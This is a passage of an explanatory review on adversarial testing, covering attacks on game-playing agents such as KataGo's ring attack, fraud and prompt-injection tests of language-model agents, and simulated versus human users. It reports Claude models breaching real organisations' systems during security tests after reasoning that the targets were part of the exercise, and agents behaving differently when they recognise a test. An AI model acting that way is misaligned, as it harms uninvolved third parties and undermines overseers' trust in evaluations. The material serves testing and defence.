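To find out how the attacker won, Gleave and colleagues hid it from the runner. They replaced the runner's observation of the attacker's position with a fixed, typical starting position and changed nothing else.

| Blocker | Blocker's win rate, runner sees it | Blocker's win rate, runner doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

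When the runner couldn't see its opponent, it did worse against the ordinary blocker but won 99% of games against the attacker. Hiding the attacker wouldn't have helped if it had been physically obstructing the runner, so the attacker had been winning by putting its body into positions that made the runner's policy choose bad movements. Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity inside the tested players' networks and found it far less typical against attackers than against ordinary opponents.

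Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the attacker, whose win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. But the retrained runner no longer played well against the ordinary blocker. A runner trained against both did better, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before the retraining. New attackers trained against the two retrained runners won at least as often as the first attacker had. But they won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner up, so the retraining seems to have removed the original weakness.

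Bui and colleagues strengthened the attack by training an imitator of the tested player and giving the attacker its predictions of the player's next move. In Sumo Humans this raised the attacker's win rate from 22% to over 70%. They also retrained the tested players, and the best of these won 88% of games in You Shall Not Pass and 91% in Kick and Defend against the strongest attacker. Their published tables cover only existing attackers, however, and in Gleave and colleagues' experiment the retrained runner also seemed safe against an existing attacker but was vulnerable to a new one.

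### A ring of stones on the Go board

The robots were poor athletes by human standards, so a stronger player might not have this weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then looks ahead. Search is measured in *visits*, and more visits make KataGo stronger. Its training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 graphics processor.

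The attackers had what Wang and colleagues call gray-box access. They could give KataGo's network any position and see which moves it favoured, but they couldn't read its weights. Each attacker started from a random network and first played an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it moved on to stronger versions and then to versions with more search. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not copy it. When searching ahead, the attacker used KataGo's network to choose the opponent's moves, whereas a program that plays itself can use its own network for both sides.

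The first attacker needed only 20 processor-days of training, 0.13% of KataGo's, to win 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It left stray stones in areas that KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules in use, the stray stones kept those areas from counting for KataGo. These wins are close to a technicality, and Wang and colleagues fixed the weakness by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, after which the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

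They trained a second attacker against the repaired program for 2,223 processor-days, 14% of KataGo's training. The table shows its win rates.

| KataGo's search per move | Passing repair | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | No | 50 | 72% |

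More search helps KataGo, but no practical amount was enough to protect it. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, one move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The last row covers only 50 games, so the true win rate there could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

The attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, with the ring closed in one and open in the other. The activity of a few channels in one layer differed greatly between the positions, but this doesn't yet explain why the network misjudges rings.

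The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single scale of playing strength can therefore rank all of them correctly.

### A person repeats the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program that other people ran on a public Go server. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each.

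Pelrine's wins show that the attack doesn't require access to KataGo's network or an exact sequence of moves that only a machine could find. Other players have since used it against several leading Go programs. The trained attacker did less well against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, probably because its search assumed that the opponent was KataGo. Pelrine could adapt to each opponent as he played.

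### Repairs to KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 this had worked against the original attacker, with KataGo's new network winning 94.1% of 2,000 games while playing without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after another 1,155 processor-days of training, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

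In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two further defences. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they built a new Go program with a *vision transformer*, in case the fault lay in the convolutional network that KataGo and similar programs use. The new program plays at about the level of the best humans when it has enough time to search. The table shows how attackers trained against each version performed.

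| Tested player | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
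| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

*Beyond the Board* (2024) describes a new attack, the gift attack, in which KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones and then tries to recapture. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a marker for moves the rule forbids. Training the gift attacker took only 6% of the compute used to train the tested network, but the attacker did worse than the ring attackers against deeper search.

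After the nine rounds, KataGo beat nearly all the attackers it had trained against. It still lost to attackers that enclosed a smaller group inside the ring or stretched the ring into a longer shape. Tseng and colleagues consider these variants about equally easy for a human to defend against, so KataGo seems to have learned to defend against particular rings rather than rings in general. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it, so the convolutional network is unlikely to be the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that meets only opponents like itself may never have to learn how to judge a ring.

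The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker had won 97% of games against the undefended program, while the separately trained attacker won just 4% against the repaired one, although it had received less than 5% of the tested player's training compute. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and suggest that training on a large enough variety of attacks might work as a defence. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defence, so attack methods that need less compute would help the defender too.

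These results apply to networks from May 2024 or earlier. According to the notes for version 1.16.5, KataGo is still improving through further training. A newer network may well beat all the published attackers, but earlier networks also beat the attackers of their time. To test a repair properly, testers have to train a new attacker against the repaired program.

### A proof for small games

*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) offers a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The method trains both sides together but lets the attacker learn much faster, so the tested player always practises against something close to its worst opponent. With enough training, the tested player's worst-case result is on average within δ of the best any policy could achieve, where δ is a chosen target error. The theorem uses learning steps proportional to δ⁴ for the attacker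 and δ⁸ for the tested player, so for δ = 0.1 the attacker's steps are about 10,000 times as large.

The proof assumes that the policy stores a separate probability for every action in every situation, and the training time grows with the number of situations. Go has about 10¹⁷² situations, so the guarantee is of no practical use there. It also doesn't cover neural networks. Liu and colleagues tested the method on Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, and on simulated sumo. New attackers did worse against their sumo players than against players trained by self-play and other standard methods. That is encouraging, but it shows a lower success rate for only one kind of attacker, as earlier tests of the retrained KataGo networks did.

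They also considered an attacker that controls the opponent only part of the time. At each step the attacker chooses the action with probability ε, and otherwise the opponent behaves normally. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, the attack changes the tested player's total reward by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000 × ε. The total reward can't exceed 1 / (1 − γ) = 100, so the bound is useful only if ε is below 0.005. It isn't useful for an attacker that controls one step in a hundred, because ε is then 0.01.

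### Developers can look inside

Developers can find some of these failures first, because they have access that outsiders usually lack. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained *white-box* attackers, which could see some combination of the tested player's action probabilities, its estimate of how well it was doing and the activity in its network at every step of a simulated football game. Across 20 tested players, the best white-box attackers did as well after 5 million steps of training as black-box attackers after 50 million.

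If the same held for stronger systems, a developer could test ten times as many repaired versions with the same amount of training. Casper and colleagues tested only players that had trained for 50 million steps, so the saving may differ for a program like KataGo. A developer who publishes the network, as KataGo's developers do, also loses this advantage over attackers.

### Repairs and attacks in 2025 and 2026

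Retraining had a similar result outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests on a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network on attacks cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, while accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96% to 94.5%. The weak point the original attacker had used most almost disappeared, but a new attacker found another.

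*When Actions Disappear* (2026) gives the attacker more power than any opponent in Go has by letting it remove some of the tested player's legal moves in small poker games. In one experiment, the player's average result fell from −0.13 to −0.89 when the removals were random and to −1.89 when a trained attacker chose them. Further training under attack didn't restore the player's performance. Because this attacker changes the game, the results show how the player copes with lost options but provide little evidence of how well it would resist an opponent that follows the rules.

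*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for game settings in which a player's policy fails. It needs no training and works with any type of player, so testers could use it before training an attacker.

### How likely is such an opponent?

If a game player has won 30,000 games in a row against ordinary opponents, then by the 3/n rule its chance of losing to such opponents is at most about 1 in 10,000. This holds however strong those opponents are, but it gives no bound for an opponent trained to beat that particular player. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a program led the public ranking of an online strategy game for two months and beat the strongest humans and earlier programs. KataGo had a comparable record when it lost to the first opponent trained to beat it.

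Whether the attacker matters in use depends on how often the system meets one. If f is the failure rate against ordinary opponents, g the rate against the attacker, and s the share of games against the attacker, the overall failure rate is

(1 − s) × f + s × g.

With f = 0.0001, g = 0.97 and s = 0.001 (one game in a thousand against the attacker), the overall rate is about 0.0011, or about eleven times the ordinary rate. If s is zero, the attacker has no effect on the overall rate.

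The value of s is probably often close to zero. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these flaws before. The opponents that moved at random almost never beat the robot runner, so ordinary opponents seem unlikely to find such an attack by chance. Training an attacker also requires a copy of the system, or at least a great many games against it. Hardly any drivers on the road want a crash, and even fewer would go through millions of steps of training to cause one.

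Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games, because in a shared task such as driving, even the best policy may be exploitable. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) demonstrates the problem in a game where players depend on each other to score. An unrestricted attacker refused to collect any coins, so every tested player scored zero, however well it played. Attackers that had to play rationally couldn't sabotage the game this way, but they still found real weaknesses. Like the limits on hostile drivers, this restriction makes the results more relevant to ordinary use.

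The objection is much weaker where an opponent gains from the system's failure, as in gambling, trading or fraud, because s can rise quickly once somebody has found an attack. Discovering the ring attack took thousands of processor-days, but Pelrine learned it from game records, and other people now use it. Importance sampling can't correct for this, because it requires the attack's natural probability. For the ring attack, that probability was practically zero before 2022 and has since depended on how many people know about it.

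## Language-model agents facing hostile simulated users and rivals

Fraudsters have a motive to attack a bank's customer-service software. Some of this software now consists of *language-model agents*, which hold conversations and call tools, such as programs that look up an account or make a transfer.

A language-model agent is tested against a second model, which follows written instructions to play a customer, a dishonest seller or another rival. The agent talks to this model and uses its own tools on a made-up database. Afterwards, a program checks the result, or another model, the *judge*, reads the transcript and decides whether the agent failed. These tests are closed-loop and black-box.

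### A fraudster calls the bank

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) is a test of this kind built on τ-bench, a widely used family of customer-service tests. The agent works for a fictional bank. It has 17 tools, which can verify a caller's identity, unfreeze a card or move money, and it must follow rules spread over 698 internal documents.

A small language model, GPT-5.4 Nano, plays the caller from a handwritten script that sets out the caller's goal, what the caller knows and doesn't know, and tactics such as urgency or false authority. The caller can't see the database, so it learns a customer's protected details only if the agent reveals them. It can change its approach after a refusal, but it hasn't trained against a particular agent as KataGo's attackers did, and a trained caller might well succeed more often. Pai and Xian avoided models with heavy safety training, such as Claude Fable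 5, because they often decline to play a fraudster, which would make the tested agents look safer than they are.

Of the 107 tasks, 90 cover ten kinds of fraud and 17 are chained attacks, in which something said earlier makes a normal request unacceptable. For example, customers may normally move money between their own accounts, but the agent should refuse the transfer if the caller has already admitted that the money is someone else's payroll. An agent that considers only the latest message will wrongly approve it.

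Each task has about three requirements, such as revealing no protected data, recognising the warning sign, or giving the right reason when handing the case to a member of staff. GPT-5.4 Nano also judges the agent, which passes only if it meets every requirement.

| Agent | Attacks resisted, of 107 | Money-mule cases, of 9 | Chained attacks, of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69 (64.5%) | 1 | 9 |
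| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 62 (57.9%) | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57 (53.3%) | 1 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53 (49.5%) | 1 | 4 |

Together, the four agents resisted only 5 of 36 attempts by money mules, who move criminal money through an account, compared with 30 of 36 attempts at card fraud. This may be because a mule can be a genuine customer who passes the identity check and asks for an ordinary transfer. Pai and Xian's abstract lists false claims by customers as the other common weakness, but in their detailed results the agents resisted false claims more often (16 of 36) than chained attacks (25 of 68) or scams that trick a customer into authorising a payment (14 of 36).

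Each agent attempted each task once, so its overall score is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. The difference between the best and worst agents is probably real, but the smaller differences between agents next to each other in the table could be due to chance.

In these runs, the search tool gave the agent the relevant bank rules. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find them itself, it resisted only 51.0% of attacks. Pai and Xian attribute the whole drop to poor searching, but only 21 of the 107 tasks specify which documents the agent needs, so other causes, including chance, may have contributed.

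The test also includes no honest customers, so an agent that suspected everyone might score well but be useless to the bank. Autoware similarly passed some Mcity scenarios by driving too cautiously. Pai and Xian plan to add matching legitimate requests.

### Dishonest sellers in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, tests shopping agents in simulated markets for restaurant meals and contractors' services. The agents search for businesses, ask questions, receive offers and pay. Other language-model agents answer for the businesses. The larger market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

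No judge is necessary, because a program can calculate how well the shopper did:

benefit to the customer = V × F − P,

where P is the price paid and V is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. F is 1 if the purchase meets all the customer's requirements and 0 if it doesn't. If the items cost $20 on average, V is $40. A suitable meal for $18 then gives a benefit of $22, while a $12 meal at a restaurant without the requested outdoor seating gives −$12.

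To test agents' resistance to manipulation, Bansal and colleagues added dishonest text to some businesses' descriptions. The text contained false awards, invented customer reviews, scare stories about competitors, or *prompt injection*, which is text disguised as an instruction to the agent reading it. A stronger form of prompt injection imitated an emergency warning against the competitors. They measured failure by the average number of payments the manipulating business received, out of a possible three.

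Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually averaged fewer than one diverted payment, though Gemini averaged 1.6 in the restaurant market under the stronger prompt injection. Prompt injection often diverted every payment by GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. False awards and reviews also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

Another model, Qwen3-14B, paid the manipulators very little, but it rarely managed to pay anyone. Testers therefore have to check that an agent can do its job before they credit it with resisting an attack.

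The dishonest text never changed during a run, so if one false claim failed, the business couldn't try another. A fixed path in a driving test has the same limitation. Sonnet 4.5 withstood these texts, but that is weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding a business that keeps adapting.

Agents also made poor choices when no one deceived them. They accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, but it was smaller in at least one case. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. A rival who knew this could exploit it by sending a mediocre offer immediately, though the researchers did not measure how much a rival could gain.

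The total benefit to customers also fell when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Since agents can do this badly in an honest market, a tester can only measure the loss caused by manipulation by comparing against honest descriptions, as Bansal and colleagues did.

### Simulated customers and real ones

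The FraudBench results depend on a language model behaving enough like a human caller. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested that assumption for ordinary customers in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). They had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, with three people per task, and then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The people and the models all dealt with the same agent, based on GPT-5.2.

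The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, in up to 77.8% of tasks. It succeeded less often with the four models trained specifically to imitate people than with human customers, but Zhou and colleagues think this is because those models had trouble following the task instructions.

The table compares how people and GPT-4o wrote as customers.

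| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once, whereas a person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, leaving the agent to work out what else it needs. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulated customers often politely suggested an alternative.

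To score the resemblance, Zhou and colleagues compare each model's figure M with the human figure H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller of M and H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. An overall index averages four groups of such scores with two other scores, which measure how closely the agent's success rates and the ratings of its work match those from people. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Many of the underlying counts come from word lists, so they miss sarcasm and other indirect rudeness.

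Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found errors in both directions. They recruited nine groups of people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, eight with about 40 people each and one with 22. Each person did 4 of 18 shopping tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how many times out of five, from zero to five, the agent succeeded with a simulated customer.

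The agent succeeded 50% of the time on average with simulated customers and 45.2% with American participants. These averages are close only because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Its success rate fell from 60% to 39.0% on the tasks where it had done better in simulation. The gap averaged 15.1 percentage points across difficulty levels, regardless of direction.

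How the tasks were selected may explain part of the first error. An agent with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so some tasks at the 0% level were probably easier than they looked. This doesn't explain the second error. The agent averaged 67.8% over all 115 shopping tasks, so chance should, if anything, have made the tasks at the 60% level look slightly harder than they were. But with three tasks per level, one unusual task can make a large difference.

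The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The choice of simulator also affected the success rate, which rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the older Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated customer and the agent stayed the same.

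### Making simulated users difficult

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls the excessive cooperation of simulated users *benevolence bias*. Researchers have responded with simulated users who insist, manipulate the agent emotionally or have malicious intentions. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) tests five agent models with this approach on 157 τ-bench tasks. Another model checks that the simulated user eventually gives the agent all the information it needs. Without that check, a user could make the agent fail by withholding an order number, and testers would learn little from a failure the agent couldn't avoid.

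The researchers left out eight tasks in which the correct response was to transfer the customer to a person. Agents facing difficult users transferred them far too often, so including those tasks would have rewarded agents for giving up. Without those tasks, however, the test doesn't measure whether an agent recognises when a difficult customer does need a person.

A difficult simulated user can be as unrealistic as a polite one. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more human, but its overall index over 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A plausibility check like those for simulated drivers would compare simulated fraudsters with recorded fraudulent calls. Neither study of human customers includes such a check, because the participants played ordinary shoppers and travellers. We therefore can't tell from these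 studies whether simulated fraudsters are too easy to resist.

### When the judge is wrong

Pai and Xian acknowledge that their judge can pass an unsafe conversation. For example, it might credit an agent for refusing the transfer even though the agent had already read out the customer's contact details. They plan to have a program check the tool calls and database first, but their published results rely on the judge alone. Using the same model as caller and judge adds another risk, because a model that doesn't recognise a certain kind of leak may fail both to elicit it as the caller and to flag it as the judge.

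Suppose the agent's true failure rate is f, the judge misses a share m of the failures, and it wrongly fails a share w of the safe conversations. The reported failure rate is then

r = f × (1 − m) + (1 − f) × w.

With f = 40%, m = 20% and w = 5%, the reported rate is 35%. If people grade a random sample of the same conversations, a tester can estimate m and w and recover the true rate:

f = (r − w) / (1 − m − w) = (0.35 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 40%.

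Judging errors distort the reported failure rate more when failures are rare. If an agent fails in one of every 1,000 conversations, and the judge misses 20% of failures (m) and wrongly flags 1% of successes (w), the reported failure rate is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the true rate. More than 90% of the reported failures are false alarms. Hostile users reduce this problem by making real failures more common.

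Zhou and colleagues also compared people's ratings with those of the model GPT-5.1. The model's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the rating scale for the agent's human-likeness and by 18% for its overall performance. The model was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

Automatic checks can disagree with customers too. τ-bench passes a conversation only if the final database matches a prescribed result. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check successful. They considered 33% of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful, leaving 67% that they considered successful. If both figures define success in the same way, the check's results were almost unrelated to whether the customer was satisfied. However, customers may not notice an incorrect change to their order, and later audits found faults in τ-bench's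 own tasks and checks. For a bank, an unauthorised transfer is a failure even if the caller is satisfied, so a database check is the better measure of that kind of harm.

Anthropic has used a testing tool called Petri to assess every one of its Claude models since Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, an automated agent tests another model through long conversations with simulated users and tools. A judging model then scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests.

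In a first trial on 14 leading models, Petri found problems in every one, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The trial looked for failures, so it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use. Unofficial notes on the second version, *Petri*, describe 362 starting scenarios, with scores averaged over three judges from different developers. Averaging reduces the influence of one judge's peculiarities, but it doesn't correct for leniency that all three share.

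### Confusing tests with real use

An agent may also recognise an artificial scenario and behave differently in it. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time when it treats a caller as real and 2% of the time when it treats the call as a test. If it recognises half of the test calls, the measured failure rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%, although the rate with real callers would be 10%. A test can also overstate the failure rate if the agent takes more risks because it assumes that a test can't cause harm.

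Careless labels, like the long, polite messages of simulated customers, may help an agent recognise a test. Pai and Xian used a language model to remove account names such as "acct_victim" and "acct_mule" from their database so that they wouldn't give away the answer. Such names would also make it obvious that the bank was not real.

Confusion of this kind can harm outsiders if testers don't contain the agent properly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. Anthropic discovered the breaches when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after a similar incident at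 OpenAI. It concluded that test environments need the same security as other systems that run its models, along with closer monitoring. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says that in September the company reported a fourth breach, from January, and engaged the evaluation organisation METR to investigate.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the signs in all four of its runs but continued. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from this comparison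 because the models faced different tasks and there were only six runs.

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that, in the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 considered in only 1% of its reasoning passages that the target might belong to an uninvolved third party. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it answered 79% of the time that the system had been built for the exercise and 21% of the time that it was a real machine included in the exercise, but never that the owner was an uninvolved third party.

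These cases show that models reason about whether a situation is real and can get it wrong, though they don't show how often agents recognise tests. The models' stated conclusions may also be unreliable. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. Its later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, also blames motivated reasoning, in which a model favours the conclusion that lets it carry on with its task. If so, asking an agent whether it thinks it is in a test isn't enough. A tester could instead run the same sealed scenario with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the failure rates.

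## Human participants as the other road users

Software agents sometimes mistake a real target for part of an exercise. People in a traffic test usually know that it is a test and that a simulated crash cannot hurt them. But they bring habits and expectations that a simulated driver has only if a programmer supplies them.

A *human participant* can drive one of the other vehicles, sit in the car that an attacker is trying to hit, or watch a test and judge how safe or realistic it looks. Participants who drive other vehicles show how people treat an automated car, and those in the targeted car show whether a human could have handled the attack. Judges help testers check whether the test's definition of failure matches what people consider dangerous.

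### Do drivers take advantage of cautious cars?

Automated cars obey traffic rules and brake for anyone who gets in their way, so other drivers might learn to pull out in front of them. TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017) describes an experiment on this question from GATEway, a British research project. Sixty drivers aged 23 to 69 each made ten short drives in a full-size Honda Civic surrounded by screens. They learned from an information sheet that automated cars avoid risks and obey traffic laws, and how to recognise one by the laser sensor on its roof.

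The study used no automated driving software. The simulated vehicles behaved the same way with or without a sensor, so any difference in how participants treated them had to come from what participants believed about automated cars.

In four of the drives, participants had to cross a road while a line of 20 vehicles passed at 20 mph. The gaps between the vehicles grew from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds in half-second steps, and participants decided when to go. They accepted an average gap of 4.62 seconds when 20% of the vehicles were automated and 4.42 seconds when 80% were. At 20 mph, the difference of 0.2 seconds is about 1.8 metres. TRL would have seen the same difference if two in five drivers had chosen a gap one step smaller.

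The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and TRL compared the drives on several other measures, so it could easily be due to chance. Some participants said afterwards that they had looked for automated cars to pull out in front of, but the participants as a group did this about as often as the mix of traffic would predict. They pulled out in front of an automated car in 20 of 109 crossings (18%) when 20% of the traffic was automated, and in 89 of 108 (82%) when 80% was. (TRL gives the total number of crossings as 207, but its figures add up to 217.) The size of the gap they accepted didn't depend significantly on which kind of vehicle came next.

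In the other six drives, participants followed a slow car on a dual carriageway and had to overtake it. Two vehicles, 24 metres apart, were coming past in the overtaking lane. Participants could pull in between them or wait until both had passed. The table shows how often they pulled in for each type of second vehicle.

| Second vehicle | Drives | Participant pulled in ahead of it |
|---|---|---|
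| Human-driven | 120 | 9 (7.5%) |
| Automated, sensor directly on the roof | 120 | 15 (12.5%) |
| Automated, sensor raised on a rack | 120 | 21 (17.5%) |

Participants pulled in most often when the automated car was easiest to recognise, which is what exploitation would look like. But four of the 60 drivers accounted for 19 of the 45 manoeuvres, and TRL considered the numbers too small for a reliable statistical test. Repeated drives by one person carry less information than drives by different people. If each person makes m drives and the correlation between them is ρ, then n drives are worth only about

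n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With six drives each and a correlation of 0.5, the 360 drives would be worth about 103.

One of the four drivers pulled in ahead of the automated car every time and never ahead of the human-driven one. He told TRL that automated cars dropped back and seemed a little easier to pull out in front of. The human-driven car would have slowed in the same way, so the label seems to have been enough to make him treat the two cars differently.

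TRL's trial was a weak test of whether drivers exploit cautious automated cars, because drivers need a motive and some experience to do so. The participants described themselves as patient and careful on a driving questionnaire, and nobody was in a hurry. At the junction, the passing vehicles held a constant speed, so participants had no chance to learn that automated cars give way. A few said afterwards that they would pull out in front of an automated car if they were in a hurry. The trial therefore provides little evidence that drivers exploit automated cars when they first meet them, and none about what drivers would do after a year of sharing the road.

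### Merging with a person or a program

In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) had people drive against software that controls a car. The software predicts how a human driver would respond to each manoeuvre it might make, then picks the manoeuvre with the best predicted outcome. Twenty participants, in ten pairs, wore virtual reality headsets and used steering wheels and pedals. In each trial, one car was on a motorway and another was joining from a slip road, and their drivers had to work out who would go first.

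After ten practice runs, each participant drove 20 trials with the other member of the pair and 20 with the program. The researchers told participants they would meet only each other. Trials between two people served as the baseline, because merging can be awkward even when no software is involved.

The collision rate was about 1% with another person (3 collisions) and 3% with the program (11 collisions), a difference that was not statistically significant. By the formula behind the 96-event rule, 11 collisions are enough to estimate a rate only to within about 59%. The rate with another person may also be too low, because the paper counts 400 trials, but ten pairs driving 20 trials together makes 200 encounters, which would put the rate at 1.5%.

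Other measures showed clearer differences. Participants spent significantly longer looking at the other car when the program was driving it, which Scarì and colleagues interpret as a higher workload. Participants also reported feeling safe less often after merging with the program, using buttons on the steering wheel. Those joining from the slip road went ahead of the program less often than ahead of a person (p = 0.024). If the researchers had counted only collisions and completed merges, they might have concluded that the program merged about as well as a person.

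The program always drove a green or grey car, and the participants drove yellow and blue ones. The researchers didn't mention the colours beforehand, but 13 of the 20 participants noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently. Several described the program's cars as unpredictable or aggressive. Five of the 13 said they responded by taking the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead, and seven said they became more cautious. One participant used the colour to anticipate dangerous behaviour and overtook the car to get away from it. Within a single session, people learned about the car and chose opposite ways of dealing with it, which testers would miss if they represented all other drivers with one model.

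The results apply to one program, which the researchers had adjusted for their simulator. Most participants were students and researchers at Delft University of Technology who already knew about automated driving. The virtual cars had no rear-view mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads to see the other car, which makes looking time a less natural measure of workload. The questionnaire asked about colours directly and may have encouraged people to report differences.

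Scarì and colleagues also excluded the 14 collisions from their analysis of workload and perceived safety because they wanted to study typical merging. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a safety tester would most want to know what people saw and did in the seconds before those collisions.

### A person in the car under attack

Testers can also have a person drive the tested car and face the same attack as the software. In principle, this gives a human baseline for hostile traffic, as recorded braking did for the cut-ins at Mcity. Capito, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *A Modeled Approach for Online Adversarial Test of Operational Vehicle Safety*, built an attacker that can test either a person or software without training against a particular driver. It replans ten times a second, looking up to two seconds ahead.

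If the attacker is already close, it assumes that the tested driver will do everything possible to get away. It chooses its accelerations u₁ to achieve

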